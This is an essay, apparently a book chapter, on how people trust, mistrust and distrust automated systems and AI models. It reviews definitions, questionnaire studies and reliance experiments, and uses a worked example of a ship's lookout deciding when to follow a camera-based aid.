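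An experiment that counts how many false answers people accept can measure how far they over-rely on a model, but it can't identify which kind of trust they have. A user who copies a wrong tax rate into a form may never have imagined that the model could be wrong, or she may have known that it could and decided that checking wasn't worth ten minutes. As with the evacuation robot, an experimenter would have to ask her beforehand what might go wrong. If she says there is perhaps one chance in ten of an error but has no idea where to look for it, her trust is uninformed.

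## Distrust and mistrust

A user who thinks an AI model's tax answer has a one in ten chance of containing an error may still trust the model. If she kept finding mistakes, she might start to doubt every answer, and eventually expect the model to be wrong and stop asking it. "Mistrust" and "distrust" both describe attitudes like these, but researchers disagree about what each word means and whether distrust is simply the lowest level of trust. They have also studied distrust less than trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that philosophers have paid it surprisingly little attention.

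### Competing uses of the words

Much of the literature on AI treats "distrust" and "mistrust" as synonyms. Peters and Visser (2023) do so explicitly in a footnote to *The Importance of Distrust in AI*. Ordinary speakers may not hear much difference either. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) asked people at an American university to rate how similar various words were when applied to automated systems. The ratings grouped "mistrust", "distrust" and "suspicion" together. Using the words interchangeably does no harm if a researcher only needs a name for the negative side of trust, but it blurs the difference between a person with vague doubts about a machine, who might welcome a demonstration, and a person who is sure that it doesn't work and might not bother to watch.

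Speakers who distinguish the two words tend to use "mistrust" for doubt or suspicion and "distrust" for conviction. The working definitions follow this usage. Distrust is a settled expectation that a system will fail or do harm, and mistrust is doubt or suspicion without that settled expectation. A driver who keeps checking the lane markings because her car twitched on the last bend mistrusts its lane keeping. If she is convinced that it will steer her into the barrier, she distrusts it. Jian and colleagues mention pilots who trusted highly automated aircraft less than simpler ones because they didn't know whether the new technology was reliable. These pilots mistrusted the new aircraft, but nothing suggests that they expected the aircraft to fail.

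In 2005, the computer scientist Steve Marsh and his colleague Mark Dibben proposed a third usage, which Marsh explains in *Can We See It?*. It follows the difference between "misinformation", which people pass on by mistake, and "disinformation", which they spread to deceive. In this usage, distrust is an active decision not to trust someone whom one expects to act against one's interests. Mistrust is a mistaken decision to trust or distrust someone. In Marsh's example, Bob mistrusts two men. He trusts Chuck to post a letter, but Chuck opens it and steals the money inside. He also takes an instant dislike to Derek, who is entirely honest, and distrusts him.

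This usage gives misplaced trust and misplaced distrust a common name, which is useful for counting both kinds of error together. But it also means that a driver who happily leaves lane keeping on in fog "mistrusts" her car, and few people would understand the word that way. An observer can't apply the term without knowing whether the decision was a mistake, whereas a driver can report her doubts before anyone knows whether they are right.

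### Untrust and the absence of trust

Someone can lack trust in a machine without distrusting it. A person who has never heard of lane keeping expects neither good nor harm from it. Marsh represents trust as a number from −1 to +1, with distrust below zero and trust above it. Zero means the person doesn't have enough information to judge.

He also places a "cooperation threshold" above zero. A person whose trust exceeds it relies on the other party. Marsh and Dibben call the region between zero and the threshold "untrust", where there is some trust but not enough for the task. Marsh's partner would let him cook her a saag paneer but not operate on her brain. She doesn't distrust him, because she doesn't expect him to harm her, but she doesn't trust him enough for surgery.

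Untrust is a useful concept for machines because people often decline to use one that they expect to work. In the earlier lane-keeping example, based on Wagner's model, the driver was better off steering herself once the chance of hitting a barrier rose above 4%. A driver who puts that chance at 5% switches the feature off even though she expects the car to hold its lane on 95 trips out of 100, so "distrust" would misdescribe what she believes.

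Marsh also argues, less convincingly, that "trust, but verify" does not describe trust at all, because a parent who keeps leaving the cinema to check on the babysitter plainly doesn't trust her. That is true of the parent, but a weather forecaster who compares a computer model with the wind at coastal stations may trust the model a great deal. She checks because a reading takes her a few seconds and a wrong forecast could kill people.

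### Justified mistrust and negative trust

Robert Hoffman and colleagues distinguish justified from unjustified trust, and justified from unjustified mistrust. Peters and Visser report that Hoffman and colleagues think people usually have a mixture of all four towards a machine. Ideally, a user learns to trust it for certain tasks and goals and to mistrust it for others. Hoffman and colleagues use "mistrust" for both doubt and conviction, so the term includes what the working definitions call distrust.

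A sonar operator, for example, has good reason to mistrust her mine-detection software when it marks no mines in an image of a boulder field, because she knows it misses more mines there. If one false alarm over a boulder also makes her doubt the software on flat sand, where it has done well in tests, that doubt is unjustified.

Hoffman and colleagues also describe "negative trust", a certainty that any machine will eventually fail. This belief is usually true. Lane keeping that fails on one trip in 1,000 will almost certainly fail at some point in 5,000 trips, though the chance of failure on any one trip is only 0.1%. A driver can have negative trust towards her navigation system, keep a paper map in the glovebox, and still use the system every day. Her negative trust becomes distrust only if she expects the system to fail on the trip she is about to make. Negative trust also rules out naive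 trust if she really expects a failure and isn't just repeating that "anything can fail".

### One scale or two dimensions

Marsh insists that distrust is not just a small amount of trust, but he places both on one scale because people can move from one to the other. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also treat them as opposites, so that more of one means less of the other. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed instead that they are separate dimensions and that a person can trust and distrust the same party at the same time.

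On their account, trust is an expectation of beneficial acts and distrust is an expectation of harmful ones. Someone with low trust lacks hope and confidence, while someone with high distrust is fearful, wary and watchful. Trust and distrust can each be high or low, which gives four combinations, illustrated here with a driver's attitude to lane keeping.

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
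| Low trust | Indifference: she has no opinion of it | Cynicism: she expects it to fail and leaves it off |
| High trust | Confidence: she uses it and seldom checks it | Ambivalence: she uses it for its benefits and watches it closely |

Lewicki and colleagues suggested that ambivalence may be the most common of the four in working relationships. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis replied in 2007 that such cases involve different tasks. A manager may trust a colleague to produce excellent research but not to present it to senior executives, because he presents badly. A separate trust scale for each task is enough to describe this. They thought it unlikely that anyone could sustain both trust and distrust towards a person in general.

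Their reply also applies to many machines. A pilot who trusts an airspeed sensor in dry air and distrusts it in ice has a different attitude to each set of conditions. Even within one set of conditions, apparent ambivalence may be a moderate expectation. A sonar operator who thinks her software finds nine mines in ten is hopeful about the nine and worried about the tenth, and her estimate of 90% explains both feelings.

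A home robot is a harder case. Suppose its owner expects it to clean the floors well but also to send recordings of her home to its manufacturer. Schoorman and colleagues could again separate the tasks, into cleaning and protecting her privacy. But she has only one decision to make, whether to keep the robot, and a single score in the middle of a scale would make her look lukewarm when she has strong feelings in both directions.

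Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill, in *Trust and distrust*, tested whether people trust and distrust at the same time by studying 56 employees of two British local councils that were reorganising. Each employee sorted cards naming feelings, such as "trusting" and "distrustful", by how strongly they felt them about the changes, and then explained the choices in an interview. The card sorts gave little support to the idea that the two feelings coexist. In the interviews, though, employees described trust and distrust as involving different expectations and being expressed in different ways. Trust and distrust may therefore have different causes and effects even if few people feel both strongly. These employees were judging an employer that could make them redundant, so the result may not apply to trust in machines. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance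 in (X)AI*, note that few empirical studies have tested the dispute.

### The trust checklist

Much of the evidence on distrust of machines comes from a single questionnaire, a twelve-statement checklist developed by Jian and colleagues. They wanted to find out whether trust and distrust are opposites, as earlier researchers had assumed without testing it.

Jian and colleagues began with seven graduate students of linguistics or English, who described trust and distrust in writing and judged which words were related to trust. This left 96 words. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. They did this for trust in general, between people or in automated systems. The higher a word's average rating for trust, the lower its average rating for distrust tended to be, with correlations of −0.95 or −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.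 Finally, 30 people compared all 435 possible pairs of 30 of the words. The researchers turned the resulting groups of words into statements that people rate from 1 to 7.

Five of the twelve statements express distrust. They describe the system as deceptive, underhanded or likely to have harmful effects, or the user as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven express trust, such as by calling the system dependable or reliable. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and don't need separate scales. Researchers therefore often reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and add up all twelve ratings.

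The correlations show only that the *words* are opposites. "Love" and "hate" are opposites too, yet people can feel both towards the same person. The participants rated words without a particular machine in mind, so their answers can't show whether someone who has used a machine might both trust and distrust it.

In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (2024), Wright, Fiore and colleagues pooled six US Army experiments in which participants worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. The experiments produced 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people. The researchers analyzed the answers using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.

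The answers formed two groups, one for the five distrust statements and one for the seven trust statements. After Wright and colleagues reversed the distrust ratings, the correlation between the groups was 0.56 across all the questionnaires and 0.69 across each person's first questionnaire. The correlation should be close to 1 if the statements form a single scale and close to 0 if they measure unrelated attitudes. An earlier study of 60 students by Spain, Bustamante and Bliss also found two distinct but related factors. Wright and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

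### Whether the wording produces the second factor

Two factors could appear even if every participant had only one attitude. All five distrust statements are negative and come first in the questionnaire, while the trust statements are positive and follow them. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which weakens the negative correlation between the two groups of answers and can make them look like separate factors.

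Suppose two people both trust a machine at 5 out of 7. The first answers accurately, rating the trust statements 5 and the distrust statements 3, and the 3 becomes 5 when reverse-scored. The second agrees too readily and rates every statement one point higher, giving 6 and 4. The 4 is unchanged by reverse-scoring, so her two scores differ by two points although she has a single attitude. If people vary in how readily they agree, a factor analysis may find a second factor that reflects this habit rather than distrust.

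To remove careless answers, Wright and colleagues deleted questionnaires that gave the same rating to all twelve statements, and those in which at least three of the first five ratings matched at least four of the last seven. This excludes people with the most extreme tendency to agree with statements, but not those with a milder one. It would also exclude an ambivalent participant who sincerely gave 6 to both groups of statements, the kind of person Lewicki and colleagues describe. The analysis therefore can't show how many people strongly trust and distrust a machine at the same time.

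Researchers could test the wording explanation by reversing half the statements in each group, for example to "I am not wary of the system" and "The system is undependable". The distinction would be real if the answers still grouped by topic, but an effect of the wording if they grouped by whether the statements were positive or negative.

Most of the checklist's trust statements concern how well the system works, while several of its distrust statements suggest bad intentions. A user who thinks a mine detector is hopeless but not deceptive would therefore score low on both trust and distrust. She distrusts it by the working definition, since she expects it to fail, but her distrust score would largely fail to reflect this.

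Another of Wright and colleagues' results fits this reading. In an experiment with 20 participants, those who thought the agent made more errors had lower trust scores in all four trials, but significantly higher distrust scores only in the first. Wright and colleagues see this as evidence that distrust is an attitude separate from trust. It may also mean that participants saw the errors as ordinary mistakes rather than signs of deceit. With only 20 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a link between perceived errors and distrust.

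On balance, the evidence is enough to justify scoring the two groups of statements separately, which has no drawbacks. But it doesn't show that people commonly trust and distrust a machine for the same task in the same conditions.

### The case for healthy distrust

Peters and Visser think the distinction matters in practice because AI models make convincing mistakes. Reducing a user's trust makes her rely less on a model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. She needs to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a particular answer, and Peters and Visser call the attitude that goes with this ability "healthy distrust".

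Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who has come to trust all its answers less might reject a quarter of them at random. On average, she rejects 20 correct answers and five wrong ones, so 80% of the answers she keeps are still right. A user who looks for signs of error might reject 15 wrong answers and five correct ones, so about 94% of the answers she keeps are right.

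To support the idea that distrust can sharpen attention, Peters and Visser cite psychological experiments in which people in a state of distrust remembered more or thought more creatively. In one study, people in a state of trust were more likely to accept misinformation. These experiments don't show that distrust helps people spot a model's errors.

The example also doesn't require two dimensions. In Lee and See's terms, the second user's trust has better resolution, because it rises and falls with the quality of the answers. She may trust the model highly on one question and mistrust it on the next without doing both at once. Peters and Visser's argument about measurement is better. If a new feature made users more watchful but left them as willing as before to use the model, a researcher who measured only trust would conclude that the feature had no effect.

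### Informed and uninformed distrust

Distrust, like trust, can be informed or uninformed. A pilot may know that ice can block the tubes that feed her airspeed sensor, what the false readings look like, and how they could lead her to fly too slowly. If the tube heating is out of order in icing conditions, she expects the sensor to fail and relies on her other instruments. Her distrust is informed because she knows how and when the sensor fails. A passenger who rejects all automation without having looked at any of it may expect the same failure, but his distrust is uninformed because he has no evidence for it.

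Everyone who distrusts a machine treats failure as a real possibility, so the second question in the test doesn't distinguish these two people. It is more useful to ask whether they treat success as a real possibility. The pilot does, since she uses the sensor in dry air. The passenger might attribute every safe flight to luck. He would then dismiss the possibility of success as someone with naive trust dismisses the possibility of failure, and more evidence might not change his mind.

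A person with informed distrust can also state its limits. The pilot's distrust ends when she leaves the icing conditions or an engineer repairs the heating. Uninformed distrust has no such end point and tends to persist, because someone who refuses to use a machine never sees it work. Someone with naive trust keeps using the machine and is more likely to find out that it can fail.

A refusal to use automation doesn't by itself show whether the person distrusts it, or which kind of distrust is involved. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Such an operator might know from experience that a controller handles certain batches badly, or he might never have tried it, or he might think it works and fear for his job. A manager who saw only that the controller was not being used could not tell whether to fix it, demonstrate it or talk to the operator about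 job security.

Informed distrust can be right for one person and wrong for another. If developers trained a diagnostic program only on data from ethnic groups other than a patient's own, and she knows this, she has good reason to distrust its diagnosis of her, even if the program works well for most patients. Distrust, like naive trust, can also be right by luck, as when a hospital director rejects a faulty program only because he dislikes computers.

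### Errors on easy tasks

A machine's errors are evidence about it, but people can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Researchers tested this in two experiments in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. The second compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with aids that also erred on easy ones, either by missing targets or by raising false alarms.

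In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult ones. In the first experiment this was plainly a mistake. Their aid missed targets only on easy trials, so they had reason to doubt it there, where they could manage without it, but not on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

A radiologist who overlooks an obvious fracture will probably overlook a faint one, because people usually master easy cases first. Malle and colleagues point out that people expect a machine's abilities to build on one another in the same way. But a task that is easy for a person may be hard for a machine, and vice versa.

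Suppose a sonar operator working alone finds 98% of the mines on clear images and 60% on murky ones, while her software finds 90% on both. She is right to prefer her own judgement on clear images. But if she sees the software miss a few obvious mines and starts to overrule it on murky images too, she rejects it where it finds 50% more mines than she does.

Failures may also hurt trust more when people can compare them with their own success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) found that a failure reduced trust marginally more when the person had got the task right alone. Errors on easy tasks are also more noticeable, because the operator can see at once that the machine is wrong. On a murky image she may never find out whether the software missed a mine, so she mostly remembers failures on clear images, where she needed it least. Her distrust may then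 be informed about clear images but uninformed about murky ones, although she feels equally sure about both.

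## When each kind of trust leads to appropriate reliance

The sonar operator who wrongly overrules her software on murky images could avoid the mistake by comparing its accuracy with her own in each condition. If all errors are equally serious, she should follow the software in the conditions where it is right more often than she is, and otherwise trust her own judgement.

### The decision rule

In an invented example, a ship's lookout has to decide whether each object ahead is a buoy or a small boat, and a camera-based aid also classifies each object. The aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. The lookout alone is right 80% of the time in both, so she should follow the aid in clear weather and ignore it in fog.

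In clear weather, the aid will still be wrong about one object in 20. Her reliance is appropriate even in those cases, because she has no indication of which objects it will get wrong. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on the expected result, so a single bad outcome doesn't show that she was wrong to rely on the aid.

The rule can change when some errors cost more than others. Suppose that mistaking a buoy for a boat costs $100 in lost time, while mistaking a boat for a buoy costs $10,000 on average because it may lead to a collision. In fog, the aid makes 40 errors per 100 objects and the lookout makes 20. If the aid mistakes 40 buoys for boats, its errors cost 40 × $100 = $4,000. If the lookout mistakes 15 buoys for boats and five boats for buoys, her errors cost 15 × $100 + 5 × $10,000 = $51,500. She should follow the aid in fog, even though it is wrong twice as often as she is.

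She may also be able to check, for example by asking the bridge to slow down until she can see the object properly. Suppose a check costs $10 and always gives the right answer, and each error costs $100. In clear weather, following the aid has a 5% chance of error, so the expected loss is $5 and checking isn't worth it. In fog, relying on her own judgement has a 20% chance of error, so the expected loss is $20 and she should check.

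People seem to weigh effort against stakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026) write in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people are less likely to over-rely on AI for an email to their boss that might be unprofessional than for judging the sentiment of a tweet. In the experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where the advice was usually wrong, participants sought AI advice less, overrode it more and answered more accurately when accurate answers earned them money.

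### How much the weather matters

With equal costs and no checking, the lookout's results depend on how often there is fog.

| Share of objects she identifies correctly | Fog in 20% of cases | Fog in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 88% | 77.5% |
| Never follows the aid | 80% | 80% |
| Follows it only in clear weather | 92% | 87.5% |

For example, with fog in 20% of cases, always following the aid gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. More generally, if *f* is the share of cases with fog, always following the aid gives 95 − 35*f* per cent. This falls below the 80% she manages alone once *f* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. So always following the same aid can improve a lookout's results on one route and worsen them on another.

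Following the aid only in clear weather is the best of the three policies whenever the cases include both fog and clear weather. Its advantage over the better of the other two is 4 percentage points when fog covers 20% of cases and 7.5 points when it covers half. The advantage peaks at about 8.6 points when fog covers 3/7 of cases, where always following the aid and never following it give the same result. If fog is very rare, knowing about the aid's weakness improves the average only slightly, though it may still prevent a serious accident.

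### What each lookout would do

A lookout with naive trust always follows the aid because he sees no reason not to, while a lookout with informed trust follows it only in clear weather. During a month without fog, they make the same decisions and are both right 95% of the time, so their employer can't tell which of them has informed trust. In fog, the naive lookout's accuracy falls to 60% and the informed lookout's to 80%.

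Naive trust can also lead to appropriate reliance. If the aid were right 85% of the time in fog, following it everywhere would be the best policy, and the naive lookout would do as well as the informed one with less effort. But this would be luck, since he would follow the aid even if it were less accurate.

A lookout who knows only that the aid is right 88% of the time on average would also follow it everywhere, which is sensible given what she knows, because she is right only 80% of the time on her own. Her trust is still uninformed, because she doesn't know where the aid fails. If the ship moves to a route where half the cases are foggy, the average she learned no longer applies, and following the aid becomes worse than ignoring it.

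Experience may not help her either. In clear weather, an aid with 95% accuracy has about a 60% chance of getting ten objects in a row right, whether its accuracy in fog is 60% or 95%. So she can't tell from ten successes in clear weather which of these aids she has. Ten successes in fog would be far more informative, because an aid with 60% accuracy in fog would get all ten right only about 0.6% of the time.

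People carry expectations from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks, and participants estimated it as they worked. When a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher on average. Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Their estimates also predicted whether they accepted the AI's output, so a good record at grammar could lead them to accept more of its travel plans.

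Some carry-over is reasonable, since a system that does one task well may be well made in general. But it makes people slower to adjust when conditions change. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) analysed data from a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. Players' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. Trust can also fail to rise when an aid improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display with an automated aid. In one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, yet trust in it declined. A lookout who first uses her aid in fog may likewise keep ignoring it after the weather clears.

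### Why it helps to know that one does not know

A lookout who knows that the aid may fail, but not when, has a reason to check its answers. If a check costs $10 and an error costs $100, as before, the three kinds of trust lead to different total costs for 1,000 objects, 200 of them in fog.

The naive lookout follows the aid every time and makes 120 errors, which cost $12,000. The uninformed lookout can't tell which answers need checking. If she checks them all, she makes no errors but spends $10,000. The informed lookout spends $2,000 checking only the 200 objects in fog and follows the aid on the other 800. The aid is wrong about 40 of those, which costs her another $4,000, for a total of $6,000.

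The uninformed lookout can also learn from her checks if she notes the weather each time. After 50 checks, ten of them in fog, she can expect to have found about four errors in fog and two in clear weather. The sample is small, but it would give her good reason to look at the weather first, and with more checks her trust could become informed. The naive lookout never starts this process, because he expects every check to confirm the aid's report.

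There is some evidence that people who trust an AI less are more likely to check it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were less willing to rely on the system used the evidence behind its advice more, although the association was fairly small. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, the questionnaire measured how much participants trusted the system, and someone with uninformed trust may trust a system a great deal.

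### How studies score reliance

Researchers scoring reliance need to separate the good advice people accept from the bad, because counting only how often people accept advice would give the highest score to those who always accept it. Accepting bad advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting good advice counts as under-reliance.

This still doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, since a person who agrees with a correct answer may have known it already. Researchers therefore often ask people to answer alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two further measures based on it. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer, as a share of the cases when they were wrong at first and the AI was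 right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer, as a share of the cases when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Here is how the three policies would score for 1,000 objects, 200 of them in fog, if the lookout's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 176 of 176 (100%) | 0 of 96 (0%) | 88% |
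| Never follows the aid | 0 of 176 (0%) | 96 of 96 (100%) | 80% |
| Follows it only in clear weather | 152 of 176 (86%) | 64 of 96 (67%) | 92% |

The informed lookout makes the best use of what she can know, but she still does not score 100% on either measure. She rejects some correct advice in fog and accepts some wrong advice in clear weather. A researcher who counted every such case as a fault would be expecting her to know in advance which advice was wrong.

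Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a related objection to scoring people by whether each piece of advice was correct. They compare people's results with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is what a rational person would achieve by always following either the AI or the human, whichever is better on average. The benchmark is what that person would achieve by choosing between them case by case with the information available. If the weather is the lookout's only clue, her baseline with 20% fog is 88% and her benchmark is 92%. Guo and colleagues measure results in payoffs, so their method can also account for some errors being worse than others.

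They distinguish two reasons for falling short of the benchmark. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, a lookout might follow the aid for 80% of objects, which is the right share, but choose those objects without regard to the weather. She would be right 86.4% of the time, which is worse than if she had always followed the aid.

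### Two experiments from 2026

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. An AI model gave a prediction for each car and was right 75% of the time. Each participant saw one of four displays, which differed in how much they showed about how the model reached its predictions. The groups were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, so each would have done better by accepting all the model's advice.

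Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so fewer than one override in three was right. They accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected only 28% of the correct advice, but rejecting correct advice caused more errors because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The rates therefore suggest that over-reliance was the main problem, while the error counts suggest under-reliance. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in earlier studies, where researchers blamed over-reliance even though teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance.

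Mishra and colleagues measured how familiar participants were with car prices and AI, and how inclined they were to trust AI, but list no measure of how accurate participants thought the study's AI was or how they thought it might fail. Participants received no feedback on their answers. Someone who overrode good advice may have thought the AI was inaccurate, or thought it was accurate but overestimated their own knowledge of cars. The results therefore can't show which kind of trust led to better decisions.

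*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what people had learned about their adviser. In four experiments, psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was always an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In each of the first four discussions, it argued for the correct answer with some students and for a wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it changed students' minds in the fifth.

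In the second experiment, nobody told the students whether their answers were right. The AI persuaded 90% of those it had advised correctly and 89% of those it had advised wrongly. The students had felt very unsure about the fifth question, so deferring to an AI was not obviously unreasonable.

The third experiment was a harder test because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The AI always argued for the wrong answer.

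| Students whom the AI talked out of a correct answer | After four correct discussions | After four wrong discussions |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference without feedback was not statistically significant. With feedback, students made much better use of the AI's record, though a good record also made them easier to mislead. Students without feedback had the same kind of discussions but little evidence of which ones had gone wrong. Experience with a machine therefore leads to informed trust only if people can find out when it was wrong.

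Jones and colleagues asked students afterwards how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students with the consistently correct AI gave an average of 3.0 in the second experiment, and those with the consistently wrong one gave 4.0. They had noticed some difference, but it did not affect how often the AI persuaded them at the end. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct, but the researchers did not ask before the discussions whether students took that possibility seriously. The study therefore measured part of what students believed about the AI's record, but not enough to separate naive from uninformed trust. An AI told to argue for wrong answers is also a much worse adviser than an ordinary assistant, so the percentages don't show how often people are misled in everyday use.

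People don't always use what they know about a system's accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told 27 people that an AI had answered about 76% of visual puzzles correctly. Participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these puzzles as it had been before, they could have reached about 76% by copying it. Participants were less likely to switch answers when they were more confident in their own.

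More detailed information may not be enough either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. One group learned how accurate the AI was overall and how often it was right about people over and under 21. The other group learned nothing about its accuracy. Both groups responded in broadly the same ways. For example, both changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they had held with near certainty. This suggests that the accuracy figures did not fundamentally change how people responded to advice, though the experiment studied beliefs and did not measure whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

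### Where the example is too simple

The conditions in which a machine fails are often harder to recognise than fog. Haze may be too thin for the lookout to notice but thick enough to interfere with the camera. If 20% of cases are foggy, and she fails to notice half of those and follows the aid in them, her accuracy falls from 92% to 90%. This is still better than always following the aid. The questions an AI model tends to get wrong may look no different from the rest, in which case a user who knows the model's error rate still can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

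People may also rely on signs unrelated to accuracy. Some of Mishra and colleagues' participants saw two additional opinions from the same AI model, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. The AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these opinions agreed. When the opinions agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but reduced overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. On the Royal Majesty, agreement between two positions was similarly poor evidence of accuracy, because both came from the same compass and speed log.

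Agreement had a similar effect in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with help from AI models. Overall, the teams were fairly cautious. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. But when the models agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time.

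The example also assumes the lookout is equally accurate for every object, but in practice she will be surer about some than others. If she recognises a particular boat and is right 99% of the time in such cases, she should overrule the aid even in clear weather. This works only if she judges her own accuracy well. A lookout who feels 99% sure but is right 80% of the time would reject advice she should have taken.

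Finally, her skill may fall below 80% if she follows the aid through years of clear weather and gets too little practice at telling boats from buoys. If her accuracy in fog fell to 55%, then under the rule she would follow the aid there too, since it is right 60% of the time. With fog in 20% of cases, her overall accuracy would drop from 92% to 88%, the same as a lookout who had trusted the aid naively from the start.

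## What each kind of trust asks of designers

If a shipping company finds that its lookouts follow a camera aid in fog, it could display the aid's accuracy in those conditions, turn the aid off in fog, or have lookouts record their own answers before they see the aid's. The best choice depends on why the lookouts follow the aid. A lookout with uninformed trust may act differently once she sees the accuracy figures, but one with naive trust has no reason to look at them because he doesn't believe the aid can fail.

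| Attitude | What the user lacks | What a designer can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed trust | Evidence of where the system fails | Short, specific evidence when the user decides whether to rely on it |
| Naive trust | A belief that it could fail | Safe experience of a failure, or a design that protects the user whatever he believes |
| Informed trust | Assurance that her evidence still holds | News of changes, and a way to check |
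| Unjustified distrust | A fair test of the system | Demonstrations in the conditions she doubts, and repair after errors |

Researchers have tested many of these remedies, but mostly without first finding out which kind of trust people had, so the evidence for matching each remedy to a kind of trust is indirect.

### Stated limitations

Designers can give uninformed users evidence at the right moment by having the machine state its own limits. Cameron, Loh and colleagues tested this in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), using a robot that guides visitors around a building but can't press the buttons in the lift. Each of 364 people watched one of four 90-second videos. In two of them, the robot asked the visitor to press the button and added that it couldn't quite reach.

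People who heard about the limitation liked the robot more and found it much clearer what help the robot needed. They were also slightly more willing to use it, averaging 4.57 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.26. Their trust in it did not change significantly.

That is a sensible response, because a robot's inability to reach a button is little evidence of whether it knows the way. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to follow the robot, so the results can't show whether stating limitations helps people rely on it more appropriately. Cameron and colleagues did find that people were more willing to use the robot because they liked it more, which suggests a risk that a modest remark will attract users without helping them judge when to rely on the robot. A more useful statement would be about the task itself, such as "I often lose my way on the third floor".

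### Explanations and user control

Designers also try to inform users by explaining a system's advice or letting them adjust how it works. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, tested both features in two experiments. In one, 526 people chose films with the help of a recommendation program. In the other, a program advised 529 people playing a game in which diners split a restaurant bill equally and each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. Participants took a test on films or the game before and after using the program.

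People learned most from an accurate program that offered no explanations or extra controls. Controls reduced learning in both experiments. Explanations reduced it in the dining game, but their effect in the film experiment was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). Rodriguez estimates these small effects at no more than about half a question on tests of eight and eleven questions.

Rodriguez concludes that the features made the programs seem more capable and led people to overtrust them. But the experiments measured knowledge, not trust. People may learn less from a good tool because they have less need to learn, as with a calculator. Rodriguez also suggests that controls may have given people a skewed view of the films. For example, a horror fan who used the recommendations a lot might conclude that horror films have the highest ratings.

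Explanations can still help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a set of five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. If an AI model answers a tax question and links to the sentence in the tax code that settles it, a user can check the answer in half a minute. If the model instead gives three paragraphs of reasoning, she may have to find the rule herself, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid.

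Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that explanations written by a language model may also contain invented facts or fail to reflect how the system reached its decision. They add that too much transparency can overwhelm users, and recommend simple explanations for ordinary users and detailed ones for developers. For the lookout, one line on the screen may be enough: "Visibility is low. This aid is right 60% of the time in fog."

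### Why disclosure often fails

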